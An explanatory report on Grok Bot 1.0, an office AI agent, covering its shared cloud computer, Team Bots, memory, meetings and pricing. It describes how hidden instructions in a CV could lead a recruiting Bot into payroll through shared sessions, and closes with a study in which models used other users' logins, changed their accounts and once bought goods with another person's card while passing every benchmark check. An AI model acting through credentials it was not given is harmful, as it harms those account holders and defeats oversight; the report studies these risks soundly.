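# Grok Bot 1.0 and its shared Team Bots

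## What Grok Bot is and who makes it

SpaceXSI, the AI company inside Elon Musk's SpaceX, released Grok Bot 1.0, its AI agent for office work, in November 2026. The company's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026) lists three changes since the beta: a whole team can share one Bot, Bots offer to take on work that nobody assigned, and they finish complex jobs faster.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using software tools. A chatbot asked for a sales email writes text for the user to copy and send, while an agent can look up the customer in a database, write the email and leave it in the mail program. Many well-known agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, mainly serve programmers. Grok Bot works across ordinary business applications, inboxes and websites, as InfoQ's *SpaceXAI Launches Grok Bot for Autonomous AI Agents* points out.

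The company that makes Grok Bot began as xAI, became SpaceXAI after SpaceX bought it in 2026, and has been called SpaceXSI since October, so much of its writing about Grok Bot uses the name SpaceXAI.

SpaceXAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) describes the usual AI product as a session that the user sets up and watches unfold, and that ends when the conversation stops. Grok Bot's designers wanted an agent that stays responsible for something after the session ends. Grok Bot therefore shows a roster of Bots, much like the list of colleagues in a messaging app, instead of a chatbot's history of past chats.

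### A job from request to result

A Bot is one named agent inside Grok Bot, with its own job, conversation and memory. A user makes one by typing a name, picking a picture and sending a first message that sets out the job, the sources to use and the actions that need permission.

In a sample request on the opening page of the documentation, SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot*, a salesperson asks the Bot to fetch this week's list of prospects from Salesforce, a customer database, and skip anyone already in a sequence of sales messages. The Bot must then research the top five accounts on the web and in Slack, Databricks and Sumble, find people to contact, and draft LinkedIn messages and emails in the salesperson's style. The drafts must be ready for approval the next morning.

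For some of these applications, the Bot can use a connector, which lets it work with the application without operating its website. Connectors rely on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for joining AI models to other software. The token that proves the user's identity stays on the connector server, so the Bot doesn't hold it. Where no connector exists, the Bot opens the site in a browser and clicks and types as a person would. It can fill in a password from a store called Vault without seeing the password, and it hands steps such as single sign-on back to the user.

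The Bot does all this on a remote computer, so the salesperson can close the laptop and go home. In the morning the drafts are ready, and nothing has been sent. By asking for drafts, the salesperson built in an approval, a point where the Bot stops until a person agrees to the next step. Grok Bot also has Auto-review, a separate AI model that checks risky actions and sends them to a person for approval when needed.

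If the drafts are good, the salesperson will probably want the same thing next week. A skill is a saved description of how to do a kind of task, such as researching an account and writing a good first email. A routine is a saved job that runs on a schedule, such as every Monday at seven, or when an event occurs. The user can also create a routine by doing the job once while the Bot follows along and saves the steps.

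Between jobs, the Bot keeps preferences, standing rules and a dated log of its work. According to SpaceXAI's *Create and manage Bots*, it saves these without asking first, and a personal Bot has no screen that lists them, so the user has to ask in the chat what it has stored. A user can tell a Bot never to send external messages without approval, and the Bot will keep that instruction in memory. But the instruction is only text that the model reads, and the company advises users to also back safety limits with approvals and Auto-review rules.

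Someone with several Bots picks one as the primary Bot, which serves as main contact and coordinates the others.

### One computer for all of a user's Bots

According to SpaceXAI's administrator guide, *Grok Bot for teams and enterprises*, each user gets one cloud computer, a remote virtual machine where the Bots use a browser, work with files and run commands. A virtual machine is software that behaves like a separate computer, so one physical server can host many. Each user's machine is a Firecracker microVM, a small, fast-starting kind that Amazon first developed. It has its own kernel (the core of an operating system), memory and virtual devices, and users cannot reach one another's machines.

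The machine is persistent, so files and sign-ins are still there the next day. Users chat, review and approve through apps on their laptop and phone. A Bot can also run tasks on the laptop if the user allows it, but by default it must ask before each task.

Users are isolated from each other, but all of one user's Bots work on the same machine and share its files, browser sessions and logins. According to the guide, "Bots isolate personalities and workspaces, not compute." Each Bot has its own screen so that several can work at once, but the separate screens give no protection.

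Suppose a user has a finance Bot that is signed in to the payroll site and a recruiting Bot that reads applicants' CVs. When the finance Bot signs in, the browser stores a session on the machine, and the payroll site accepts any visit that comes with that session. The recruiting Bot shares the browser sessions, so it can open payroll too, without a password. If hidden instructions in a CV misled the recruiting Bot, the damage could reach payroll. File permissions would be a weak defence because, by default, Bots can run commands as root, the account that overrides them, though administrators on the Enterprise plan can switch this off. Every Bot the user runs can also use any connector that the team permits.

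The Bots share a computer so that one can pick up files another has left and users don't have to sign in twice. In its documentation, SpaceXSI warns users to treat every login and file as available to all their Bots. It also tells them to sign out of accounts that no Bot needs any more and to set up a separate user account for any job that requires its own credentials. Deleting a Bot erases its conversations, memory and routines, but files and sign-ins can remain on the shared computer.

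SpaceXAI's marketing document *Grok Bot for Enterprise* (2026) says that each Bot "runs on its own computer in the cloud", which contradicts the administrators' guide. The guide deserves more trust because it is more detailed and is meant for security reviewers. The one exception is the Team Bot, which its owner has shared with colleagues and which has its own computer for group conversations.

### SpaceXSI and Cursor

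Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026, three years after he founded it (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*). On October 4 Musk posted that the unit, by then called SpaceXAI, would become SpaceXSI, short for SpaceX Super Intelligence. *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (Reuters, 2026) and *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026) both link the new name to President Trump's push to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

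SpaceX acquired the AI coding tool Cursor separately, by buying its maker, Anysphere. In April 2026, Anysphere agreed to train models with SpaceXAI and gave SpaceX an option to buy the firm. SpaceX took up the option in an all-stock deal worth $60 billion, according to the technology site The Stack. Cursor (2026) announced on August 14 that the purchase was complete.

The evidence suggests that Cursor's staff developed Grok Bot. The launch post names no team, but in the August 14 announcement Cursor described its path from completing lines of code to "building AI teammates", with a link to Grok Bot's page. Grok Bot also runs in Cursor's cloud, team members sign in with Cursor accounts, and administrators manage it from Cursor's dashboard. Tsai (2026) collected reactions to the beta in *Grok Bot*, including a post by Kun Chen, an outsider who was "80% sure" that Cursor's product team had built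 it.

Cursor's coding tool has since been renamed Grok Build. Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, reproduces the company's post on X, dated November 30: "Today, Cursor becomes Grok Build." Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reported the change the same day. Only the product has a new name, and Anysphere continues to exist as a subsidiary. SpaceXSI already had a terminal coding tool called Grok Build, which now becomes a companion to the renamed desktop app. Grok Bot is separate from both tools, and its documentation still uses the name Cursor for plans, accounts and the dashboard.

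### From prototype to enterprise product

John Bai, in another post that Tsai collected, recalled that Grok Bot began as a small exploration of what an "ambient computer assistant" might look like, a helper with an expressive face that could also use the computer. ClawBeat's *How we built Grok Bot in a month* (2026), a machine-written summary of an interview with Roman Ugarte, who led the development, gives the most specific account of the timing. According to the summary, a small team had a working internal product after four weeks and launched it publicly three weeks later. The team wrote it from scratch instead of adding it to Cursor, and personally helped nearly 300 early users get started. If the summary is right about the number of weeks, work began in the second half of June, when the two companies were partners but had not yet combined.

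The public beta opened on August 11, three days before the purchase of Cursor closed. (InfoQ gives the opposite order.) SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) says the prototype "took off across the company", with teams using Bots for sales, marketing, office operations and bug fixes. Subscribers to SuperGrok Heavy, Cursor Ultra and Cursor Teams Premium got access on desktop and iPhone, and large organisations could join a waiting list. Ten days later, SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot is now included with more plans* (2026) announced the beta's extension to further plans.

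The launch post contains no measurements, only a few remarks from people identified by first name and department. Bennett, in Sales, reports feeling "2-3x more efficient" because the Bot does the work "without me verifying and reviewing". That is one employee's impression, and some of the time saved would have gone into checking the result. Praise from outside was not quite independent either. Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot work assistant* inferred from posts on X that the company had given out early access and "not surprisingly landed glowing reviews".

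Enterprise access followed on September 3, with controls that large organisations tend to require. Administrators on the Enterprise plan can limit which staff may use Grok Bot and which sites its cloud computers may reach, and can keep a record of the Bots' tool calls, commands and page visits. Grok Bot stays off on that plan until an administrator enables it. On the smaller Teams plan it is on by default and, according to the administrators' guide, there is no switch to turn it off, although certain older privacy and billing settings block it.

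The company said in the same announcement that thousands of organisations had adopted Grok Bot, including Legora, Supermicro and ServiceTitan. It gave no exact count of customers or users. The post also refers to "millions" of Bots, but the word is in square brackets, as if the figure still needed checking.

SpaceXSI has evidently edited some of these posts after publishing them. When Tsai quoted the August 11 announcement in late September, its list of eligible plans had grown well beyond the original three. A post on customer support by SpaceXSI (2026) is dated September 22 but uses a company name that Musk announced on October 4. Such edits also make the date of version 1.0 a little less certain. The company's own post is dated November 2, while TMTPost's *Grok Bot大升级，AI同事开始抢活干*, a Chinese report of November 12, places the release early that same morning. Both sources put the release in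 November, and a gradual release could explain why they differ on the day.

### Which models it runs on

When the beta launched, Constellation Research noted that the company did not appear to have disclosed which AI models Grok Bot uses. The administrators' guide states only that "Grok Bot manages model selection", without specifying which models it chooses from or whether harder jobs get stronger models.

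SpaceXSI's own Grok models are the most likely to power Grok Bot. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the company trained Grok 4.5 alongside Cursor and released it in July, promoting it for coding and agentic work. Grok 4.6 came out on August 12, the day after the Grok Bot beta opened, and Cursor presented it as an early look at what the two companies could build together. Although Grok Bot and the Grok models share an owner, Grok Bot may use other models. It runs on the infrastructure of Grok Build, formerly Cursor, which still offers models from other developers.

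The gap limits what anyone can infer from public tests. In a passage Tsai quotes, the independent tester Artificial Analysis put Grok 4.6 five points above Grok 4.5 on its Intelligence Index. A buyer cannot apply that result to Grok Bot without knowing which model it uses. For the same reason, if a Bot does a job better in November than in August, an outsider cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from Grok Bot's own software and how much from a newer underlying model.

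## What version 1.0 added and what it costs

SpaceXSI's launch post describes three improvements in version 1.0. Teams can bring their shared Bots into Slack, Microsoft Teams and video calls. Bots can follow up on unfinished tasks and offer to take on work. The company also says they are "faster and more reliable" at using a browser and at complex work such as building presentations, and that they need fewer resources for each task.

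All of these comparisons are between 1.0 and the product that SpaceXSI launched on August 11. The company kept adding features between the two releases, so customers using Grok Bot in late October already had much of what the post describes.

### When it came out

The post is dated November 2, but the public launch probably took place on November 11 in the United States, which was early November 12 in Beijing. TMTPost published its report at 11:26 that morning and described users tagging their own Bots in replies to the launch video, which suggests that the launch had just happened rather than taken place more than a week earlier.

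Dates on the company's website are weak evidence of when a post first appeared, because the company has changed some of them. According to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Website* (2026), a log of changes to the site, the announcement of the Grok 4.5 model went up on July 8, the same day Axios reported the release, and the company later changed its date to July 16. The company also changed the date on a post about Grok Bot's plans, which first appeared on August 21. SpaceXSI (2026) lists that post under August 26 in its news index, with cheaper plans added to the summary.

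The same habit doesn't explain this gap, because in both of those cases the new date was later than the true one, while November 2 is earlier than the reported launch. The company may have written the post on November 2 and held it back, or begun a gradual release that day. TMTPost's dates aren't perfect either, since it puts the launch of Team Bots on September 26, two days before the date on the company's announcement.

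### What the beta already had

Most of the dates below come from TMTPost's chronology. The date for Team Bots comes from the company's post. The voice and finance features come from a video that Musk shared on September 30, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Bot adds team workspaces, Plaid finance tools, and voice calls* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What SpaceXSI added |
|---|---|
| August 11 | Public beta, in which a user's Bots could already work in parallel and hand tasks to each other |
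| September 28 | Team Bots, with access from Slack |
| By September 30 | Voice calls, and a link to users' bank accounts through the finance service Plaid |
| October 2 | Offers from the primary Bot to take on tasks |
| October 11 | Email addresses for Bots, and purchases that the user authorises |
| October 22 | Pages, which are reports and dashboards that users and Bots edit together |
| Late October | Requests to a Bot from any post on X, by tagging @bot |
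| November | Version 1.0, with video meetings, Microsoft Teams, shared app logins and a review step for what a Team Bot learns |

Teams had therefore been able to share Bots for more than a month when 1.0 came out. SpaceXSI's *Team Bots* (2026) describes a Bot that already had its own files, instructions, app connections and memory, and that anyone on the team could question in private or in a Slack channel. With version 1.0, an owner can now share a Bot with particular people or groups, and Managers can let it use their own app logins if an administrator permits it. The owner or a Manager must also approve anything an ordinary member teaches the Bot before it reaches the rest of the team.

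The offers to take on work also predated November. They had been available since October 2, and SpaceXAI had written about "work that starts without a prompt" in its September essay on the product's design.

The addition of Microsoft Teams helps companies that don't use Slack, but it takes some setting up. According to SpaceXAI's administrator guide, a Grok Bot team administrator must first sign in with a Microsoft Teams or Global administrator account. A Microsoft Teams administrator then approves each Bot separately in Microsoft's admin centre. In a large company, the two administrators may be different people, and the Microsoft Teams administrator may have no particular interest in Grok Bot.

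TMTPost also lists smaller changes in 1.0, including better connections to Gmail, Google Calendar and GitHub, a revised approval process, and tools for managing Team Bots and analysing their use.

### Bots in meetings

A Bot can now attend video calls on Google Meet, Zoom and Microsoft Teams, which is probably the most visible new feature. The user sends it the meeting link and approves its request to attend, and the host then lets it in. If the user has connected a calendar, the Bot can also join scheduled meetings automatically.

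During the call, the Bot transcribes what people say and can answer questions in the meeting's text chat. In a meeting about a product launch, for instance, a colleague could ask it about last week's pricing decision. After the call, the Bot writes a summary and a list of tasks, and it can start on some of those tasks itself. The user can also ask it about the meeting later.

A Bot may not be able to speak in a meeting. TMTPost notes that the official documentation confirms only text chat. Grok Bot does have voice calls, in which a Bot can search its chats and handle interruptions, so the company has some of the technology a Bot would need to speak in meetings.

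Bots were already attending meetings during the beta. In an August 21 post, SpaceXAI listed a "Meeting stand-in" among their jobs. It joined a meeting when the user couldn't, took notes and sent a summary. The post doesn't explain how this worked, but a Bot with a browser could presumably open a meeting link as a person would. If so, version 1.0 turned an improvised job into a built-in feature with its own permissions.

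Meetings are available on Team, Enterprise and Ultra plans, and Enterprise administrators can turn them on or off. When meetings are off, Bots can't join them or read the records of past ones. A Team Bot can join a meeting only if its own team allows meetings.

The other people on a call also have some say in whether a Bot can join. Microsoft's *Identify bots joining your Teams meetings* (2026) describes a feature that labels outside bots in the lobby, so the organiser can identify them before letting them in. Microsoft's *Block all identified external bots automatically from joining your meetings* (2026) describes an option, planned for August, that lets administrators keep all such bots out. Neither entry names Grok Bot, and the block works only on bots that Microsoft Teams recognises. But salespeople who want a Bot to take notes on customer calls should expect some customers to turn it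 away.

### Is it faster?

SpaceXSI gave no figure for how much faster or more reliable its Bots have become. TMTPost points out that the company has not disclosed an overall success rate or any comparison of speed or resource use. There also seems to be no independent test that compares Grok Bot before and after the release.

The company has published one cost figure for a real job. In September, SpaceXSI wrote that its own Bots had resolved customer support tickets for as little as $0.20 to $0.30 each. That figure predates 1.0, so it can't show whether the new version costs less to run.

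Some improvement is still likely, because SpaceXSI worked on how Bots control the browser and sign in to websites, and agents can easily get stuck on both. Grok Bot may also be faster because of Grok 4.7, a model the company released on September 21 and advertised as "Twice as fast, at half the price of comparable models."

Grok Bot may also use models from other companies. In October, Rakt (2026) reported in the French magazine Journal du Geek that Musk had announced Grok Bot would be able to use whichever model best suited a job, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, an image model from Midjourney and a music model from Suno as examples. Customers can't hold the model constant to see what difference it makes, because Grok Bot "has no model picker, for members or admins", according to the documentation quoted in *Grok Bot pricing 2026*, an August article by the software vendor eesel AI.

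A fair test would give both versions the same set of office jobs, such as correcting fifty customer records or turning a report into a presentation. Each job would need several runs, because an agent can succeed once and fail the next time. The Bots would also have to start with the same files, logins, memory and skills. Otherwise a Bot might do better in November only because it had gathered three months of information about a user's habits.

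People who don't know which version produced a piece of work should then judge whether it is usable. Completion time should be measured from the request to the usable result, including the time people spend on approvals and corrections. A Bot that finishes a presentation in ten minutes but leaves an hour of corrections takes longer overall than one that takes half an hour and leaves none.

Cost should also be measured per success. Suppose the beta cost $1.00 per attempt and succeeded half the time, or $2.00 per success. A newer version that cost $0.80 per attempt but succeeded 40% of the time would also cost $2.00 per success. The customer would save nothing, even though the newer version used fewer resources per attempt, as SpaceXSI claims 1.0 does.

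Outsiders can no longer run the beta half of this test. The Bot runs in the cloud, so reinstalling an old copy of the app wouldn't bring back the old Bot. SpaceXSI could do the test if it has kept the earlier version.

Some Enterprise customers could still get a rough answer from the log of their Bots' actions, which includes whether a scheduled routine succeeded and how long it took. A company that has run the same weekly routine since September could compare the weeks before and after 1.0. It could see whether the job had got quicker, but not whether the cause was the new software, a new model or what the Bot had learned.

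### Plans, prices and allowances

Grok Bot comes with broader subscription plans and isn't sold separately. SpaceXSI's *Meet Grok Bot* lists these plans as Premium, Super and Ultra. Team customers choose one of the same three levels for each seat, and large organisations negotiate a price with sales.

| Plan | Monthly price | Grok Bot usage | Team Bots | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premium, individual | $30 | A weekly allowance | No | No |
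| Super, individual | $100 | 3.5 times Premium | No | No |
| Ultra, individual | $200 | 12 times Premium | No | Yes |
| Team | $30, $100 or $200 per seat | Depends on the seat | Yes | Yes |
| Enterprise | By agreement | By agreement | Yes | Yes, if an administrator allows them |

Team Bots require a team or enterprise plan. They are available with a $30 team seat but not with the individual Ultra plan, which costs $200 a month.

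The amount of usage included in Premium costs $30 on that plan, about $28.60 on Super and about $16.70 on Ultra. Super offers almost no discount for buying more usage, though it adds priority access to models at busy times. Ultra is much better value for heavy users.

But people outside the company can't easily tell how much work these allowances cover. In August eesel AI noted that neither the product page nor the documentation gave the size of the weekly allowance in tokens or dollars, and the current product page still gives only multiples. AI companies commonly charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. A buyer who needs a Bot to research 200 sales prospects a week has to try it to find out whether the allowance is enough.

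Once the weekly allowance runs out, further use costs extra, billed by the tokens the model processes. eesel AI points out that a heavy Tuesday can leave a user paying extra until the allowance resets. If 1.0 uses fewer resources, the allowance should last longer, unless SpaceXSI reduces it.

Access to Grok Bot has become much less expensive since the beta began. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Bot is live* (2026) lists the launch prices as $200 a month for Cursor Ultra, an individual plan, and $120 a seat for Cursor's premium team plan. Just over two weeks later, on August 26, Tech Dev Notes (2026) recorded prices on the Grok Bot page of $20 a month for the Pro plan and $30 for SuperGrok. The company introduced the current plans on October 12 with The X Subscription, which combines Grok, Grok Bot, Cursor and X Premium.

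Older subscriptions continue alongside the new ones. According to Cursor's *Plans and billing*, customers can also get Grok Bot through the former Cursor Pro, Pro+, Ultra and Teams plans, a linked SuperGrok or X Premium+ account, or a seat on a self-service Grok Business plan. Parvez (2026), in *SpaceXAI Grok Bot Availability Just Keeps Growing*, called this a "jumble of subscription plans", which seems fair.

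When a member talks to a Team Bot in private, the work normally counts against that member's own usage. But people in the company's Slack workspace can use some Team Bots without belonging to the Grok Bot team or linking an account, and the replies they get count against the team's usage. This access is on by default, though administrators can turn it off. A popular Bot in a busy Slack workspace could therefore add a lot to the team's usage by answering people outside the team.

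### The user with 21 Bots

A Reddit post that TMTPost retells suggests how quickly extra charges can grow. Its author, who is not a programmer, runs several social media accounts and a small content business. Within a few weeks of first asking Grok Bot to research topics, write articles and schedule posts, this user had 21 Bots.

The Bots were organized something like a company. A general manager Bot received the user's instructions and passed them on to four researchers, an editor-in-chief, a writer, a proofreader, a copyright checker, a designer and a video editor, among others. Other Bots handled advertising, sales, finance and administration. One Bot created and modified other Bots, another audited changes to the system, and a third monitored usage and costs. Each Bot had its own working rules as well as a set shared by all, and the Bots had a group chat for management.

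The user was fairly satisfied with the work but not with the bill. In a single day, the Bots ran up about $180 in extra charges on top of the $200 Ultra subscription. That was more than half of the month's $325 in extra charges, which brought the total to $525. Even with a Bot in charge of costs, the user couldn't find out how much each Bot had spent.

The user suspected that the Bots were spending much of the money on talking to each other, handing over tasks and rereading the rules. That's plausible, because a language model doesn't retain the rules between calls, so the software has to send the relevant text again each time. Suppose the shared rules ran to 5,000 tokens, an article passed through eight Bots, and each Bot called the model ten times with the rules included. The model would process the rules 80 times, for a total of 400,000 tokens, not counting the article itself. AI companies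 often charge less for text that a model has just processed, so the cost wouldn't rise quite in proportion, but the user would still be paying for a lot of repeated rules.

A single Bot would also have to read its instructions repeatedly, but it wouldn't need to explain the article to seven other Bots. The user asked Reddit whether two or three Bots, each responsible for a whole process, would do better, and for a small content business they probably would. Separate Bots make more sense when jobs can run at the same time and require little shared information.

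This is one person's account, and nobody can confirm where the money went without a breakdown by Bot. The setup it describes is also unusually elaborate, so a person with one Bot that drafts a weekly report has much less reason to worry about the cost.

Still, Grok Bot lacked an obvious safeguard, a spending cap of its own. In August eesel AI quoted the administrators' documentation: "There is no Grok Bot-specific spend cap yet." That wording does not rule out a limit on the whole account, but such a limit would not let a customer set a separate budget for Grok Bot. The documentation described paid usage beyond the allowance as something that eligible accounts "can add", so individual customers may be able to avoid unexpected charges by not adding it. Teams had less protection, because extra paid usage was on by default for the Teams plan, according to an older version of Cursor's billing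 page.

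## How a team shares one Bot

A Team Bot starts as one person's Bot, and that person remains its owner after sharing it. In its September launch post, SpaceXSI advised customers to build each Team Bot around a role or workflow that a team shares. The company uses its own Team Bots to brief account teams each morning, coordinate engineering projects and answer questions about company data.

The owner can run the Bot alone or with Managers, who may also configure it. Colleagues who only talk to the Bot are ordinary members.

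### What a Team Bot carries

SpaceXSI divides a Team Bot's setup into context, plugins, credentials and memories. Context means files, instructions and skills, such as a brand guide or a saved way of writing press releases. Plugins let the Bot work in applications like Salesforce, Notion and GitHub. Each person connects their own account, or the owner configures the plugin for the whole team. Credentials, typically API keys, give the Bot access to services that have no plugin. An API key is a long password that one program uses to identify itself to another. Memories hold what the Bot has learned from its work.

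Digital Matters' *What Are Grok Team Bots?* (2026), a blog post that quotes documentation from early October, lists limits of 25 credentials per Bot and 256,000 characters per file. The file limit is roughly 40,000 words of English, enough for a long staff handbook.

A user can also publish a Bot as a template. The Bot writes up its identity, description, skills and routines, and the user sends colleagues a link. Each colleague who accepts gets a separate Bot with the same starting setup. According to SpaceXSI's documentation, the copy does not include the original's computer, logins or conversation history.

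After that, the copies diverge. If eight people copy a Bot that checks expense claims and the company then changes its hotel limit, the author can update the template, but the eight would probably have to correct their own Bots. With a Team Bot, the owner makes the change once for everybody. A template suits colleagues who want the same starting point but plan to adapt their Bots separately.

Templates can also reach people the author didn't intend. A new template link is public unless the team has restricted it, and anyone with the link can read the Bot's instructions. SpaceXSI tells authors to remove keys, internal web addresses and customer data before sharing a template. Public templates are off by default for Enterprise teams and allowed by default for other teams.

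### A private chat and a Slack channel

In a hypothetical museum fundraising office, Maria builds a Grants Bot that helps her colleagues apply to charitable foundations. She gives it the museum's style guide, past applications and a skill for drafting budgets. She adds a Google Drive plugin, which each person signs in to separately, and a key for a paid database of foundations. Dev is a Manager of the Bot, and Lena and Omar are ordinary members.

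Lena opens the Bot in the desktop app and asks it to draft a grant application to bring schoolchildren to the museum. Although Maria built the Bot, it normally works on Lena's cloud computer. It asks Lena before using her Drive account, and if she agrees, it can open anything she can open there. It uses Maria's key for the foundation database. The work counts against Lena's usage, and only she can read the conversation. According to SpaceXSI's administrator guide, even the owner and the Managers can't see it.

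A direct message to the Bot in Slack works the same way, and so do routines. If Lena asks for a list of deadlines every Monday, the job runs as Lena and sends the list only to her.

Digital Matters points out that because all of Lena's Bots share one computer, Maria's instructions run with access to every site and file that Lena's other Bots can reach. If Maria wrote a careless skill for tidying up old drafts, it would act on Lena's drafts. Members should therefore trust a Team Bot about as much as they would trust a program written by the same colleague.

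Omar tags the Grants Bot in a Slack channel and asks which foundations have turned the museum down. The Bot has its own Slack app and handle, so anyone in the channel can give it work. This time it runs on its own computer, separate from the four colleagues' computers. Everyone in the channel can read the question and the answer.

It is a little less clear whose accounts the Bot uses in a channel. Runbear, which sells a competing agent for team chat, writes that a Team Bot uses only its owner's apps there and asks before using anyone else's. That fits the administrator guide, under which the apps Maria and Dev add are available in every chat. So if Omar made a request, the Bot could search the foundation database immediately but would have to ask before opening his Drive.

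Omar's question probably counts against his own allowance, because he has a linked account, but this is also slightly uncertain. Runbear reported in a comparison written during the beta that each request counted against the allowance of the person who made it. The current guide confirms this for private chats and direct messages, and says the team is charged for requests from people without a linked account.

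Omar can also have the Grants Bot pass part of a job to one of his personal Bots. SpaceXSI's *Message and collaborate* explains that the Team Bot then acts for the person who mentioned it, and that the reply appears in the same Slack thread. The whole channel can therefore end up seeing something from Omar's private work. A personal Bot can't pass on work like this from a channel, because in a shared thread it doesn't act for any particular person.

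In Microsoft Teams, too, members link their accounts. After administrators finish the setup, they can see who has linked an account, unlink individual members, or remove the Bots from Microsoft Teams.

### How a remark becomes team knowledge

The Grants Bot keeps two kinds of memory, one for each person who talks to it and one for the team.

If Lena mentions in her private chat that she likes short first drafts, the Grants Bot can save this without asking and will write short drafts for her from then on. Omar's drafts don't change. The Grants Bot also doesn't receive the facts that Lena's personal Bots share among themselves, such as her time zone.

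Lena then mentions that one foundation now rejects applications without an audited budget. This isn't personal to Lena and would help anyone who applies there, so the Bot can propose it as team knowledge. Maria or Dev has to approve it before it reaches the others. Dev confirms it on the foundation's website and approves it. When Omar starts an application to the same foundation the following week, the Bot asks him for an audited budget.

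According to SpaceXSI's documentation, a Team Bot doesn't save anything personal about a member for the team. But some remarks are hard to sort, such as "Lena is on leave in March, so Omar will finish the application." The team needs to know that Omar is taking over, but Lena might prefer to keep her leave private. An AI model has to separate the two, and Dev is the last person who can catch a mistake.

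Approval also works better for facts that are easy to check. Dev can look up a foundation's rules in a minute, but he can't easily check a claim that a certain donor dislikes phone calls. If the Bot makes twenty suggestions a day, he may start to approve them without much thought. A note that was true when he approved it can also go out of date. The documentation advises users to keep facts that change in the system they come from, and to have the Bot check the current data before an important decision. For the museum, the Bot should check the foundation's website again next year, even though it already has a note of the rule.

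### Three settings and their defaults

Maria and Dev control what the Grants Bot contains, while the museum's administrators control three settings that affect who can reach it and through which accounts.

| Setting | Default | What the default means |
|---|---|---|
| Bot sharing | Everyone | Any member can share a Bot with colleagues |
| Allow Shared Logins | Off | Managers can't let other people act through their app accounts |
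| Slack Workspace Access | On | People in the company's Slack can use some Team Bots without being on the Grok Bot team |

All three seem fairly new, because they don't appear in Cursor's *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise*, an earlier copy of the same guide.

An administrator can restrict sharing to administrators, but Bots that members have already shared stay shared. To restrict access to those Bots, the administrator has to change who has access to each one in the list of Team Bots. Administrators can delete a Bot that its owner hasn't shared, but can't open it.

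Shared logins deserve the most caution, and SpaceXSI has sensibly left them off. If the museum turned them on, Dev could share his donor database login with the Grants Bot. Lena could then ask the Bot to correct a donor's address, even if she had no database account herself. The Bot would make the change through Dev's account, so the database would presumably record it as Dev's work. If Lena had the Bot delete the wrong donor, Dev would have to explain the mistake.

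By default, more people can use a Team Bot in Slack than during the beta, when, according to Runbear, a Team Bot answered only team members who had linked their accounts. Someone in the museum shop who has never used Grok Bot may now be able to question the Grants Bot in Slack, but only if Maria has shared it with the whole organisation, or with the whole team if the company has only one. Slack guests never get access, and neither does anyone in a Slack Connect channel, a channel that two companies share.

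For a Bot with anything sensitive in it, Maria's simplest protection is therefore to share it with named people from the start.

### Why the owner's files reach every chat

Anything the owner or a Manager adds to a Team Bot, including files and secrets, is available in every teammate's chat. This is because the Bot runs on Lena's computer when Lena talks to it, on Omar's when Omar does, and on its own in a channel. If the style guide stayed on Maria's computer, the Bot couldn't use it anywhere else.

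A file's original permissions don't carry over when it is uploaded to a Bot. Suppose Maria uploads last year's budget to show the Grants Bot how the museum lays out its figures, and one page lists salaries. Only Maria and Dev could open that budget in Google Drive, but now Omar can ask the Bot what the chief curator earns. Maria could instruct the Bot not to discuss salaries, but a model can misread or ignore an instruction. Deleting the page before uploading the file would be much safer.

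Keys raise the same problem. Lena signs in to the Drive plugin herself, so it gives her only her own access, but Maria's key to the foundation database gives everyone whatever access the key has. If the key also permits buying paid reports, Lena and Omar can have the Bot buy them. Maria should use a read-only key, if the database offers one, and put anything meant only for her and Dev in a second Bot.

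### Why pool what a team knows?

The best argument for a Team Bot is that the people who know a job best maintain the Bot for it, as members of SpaceXSI's sales staff argue in *Your next sales teammate should be a Grok Bot* (Wang, Robertson and colleagues, 2026). When they improve it, every user benefits without changing anything. At the museum, Maria may have written fifty grant applications and Omar two. If Maria maintains a Bot, Omar can draw on some of her experience at ten in the evening, when she isn't there to ask.

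Other companies make a similar argument. A lesson in an Anthropic course, *why multiplayer ai matters*, describes an invented team whose members each use AI alone. They get faster at their own tasks, but what each one learns stays with that person. Hasan and Vesal (2026, *AIM*) of Microsoft object that existing memory systems for AI agents store memory separately for each user, so knowledge that could help everyone isn't shared. Their own system keeps both private and shared memory. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) separates reusable experience, which the system shares, from personal preferences, which it doesn't. Grok Bot's two kinds of memory follow much the same idea.

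The closest evidence from real offices comes from Google. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that the company had put into the group chats and shared documents of more than 20 of its teams. Over five months, the agent and its users exchanged over 41,000 messages. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams, choosing some who liked the agent and some who didn't.

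Interviewees used the agent to keep track of changing projects, hand off administrative work and find links between related projects. One called it a "lifesaver", but others had to manage it or ignore it. Several described in detail how shared agents go wrong, and the study is more informative about this than about whether the agent saved time overall, which it wasn't designed to measure. Some of the study's authors had built the agent, but the interviewers had not, and they analysed the interviews independently.

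### Borrowed authority

An agent that works for several people may use one person's authority to do something for another. Computer scientists call such a program a confused deputy. The agent can make this mistake without being attacked, just by using the wrong login.

In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how easily this happens. They took 763 past logins from all 99 users of AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps, and put them into one shared memory. They then gave the system tasks and checked which notes it retrieved. For 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required, the retrieved notes included another user's login. Across 54 combinations of notes and search methods, the figure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%. Only a separate store for each user eliminated the problem.

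However, the agents rarely used what they found. In the main version of the test, a DeepSeek model never acted in someone else's account in 60 runs. But when the researchers removed the user's own login and left only another person's, worded as if it were the user's, seven models, including Grok 4.7, used the wrong login in 80% to 94% of runs. Grok 4.7 did so in 28 of 35 runs, and in 9 of those it changed something in the other person's account.

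Ordinary tests can miss this sort of error. In one run, the DeepSeek model used another person's saved card to buy the earbuds the user wanted, and still passed all nine of the benchmark's checks because the user got them.

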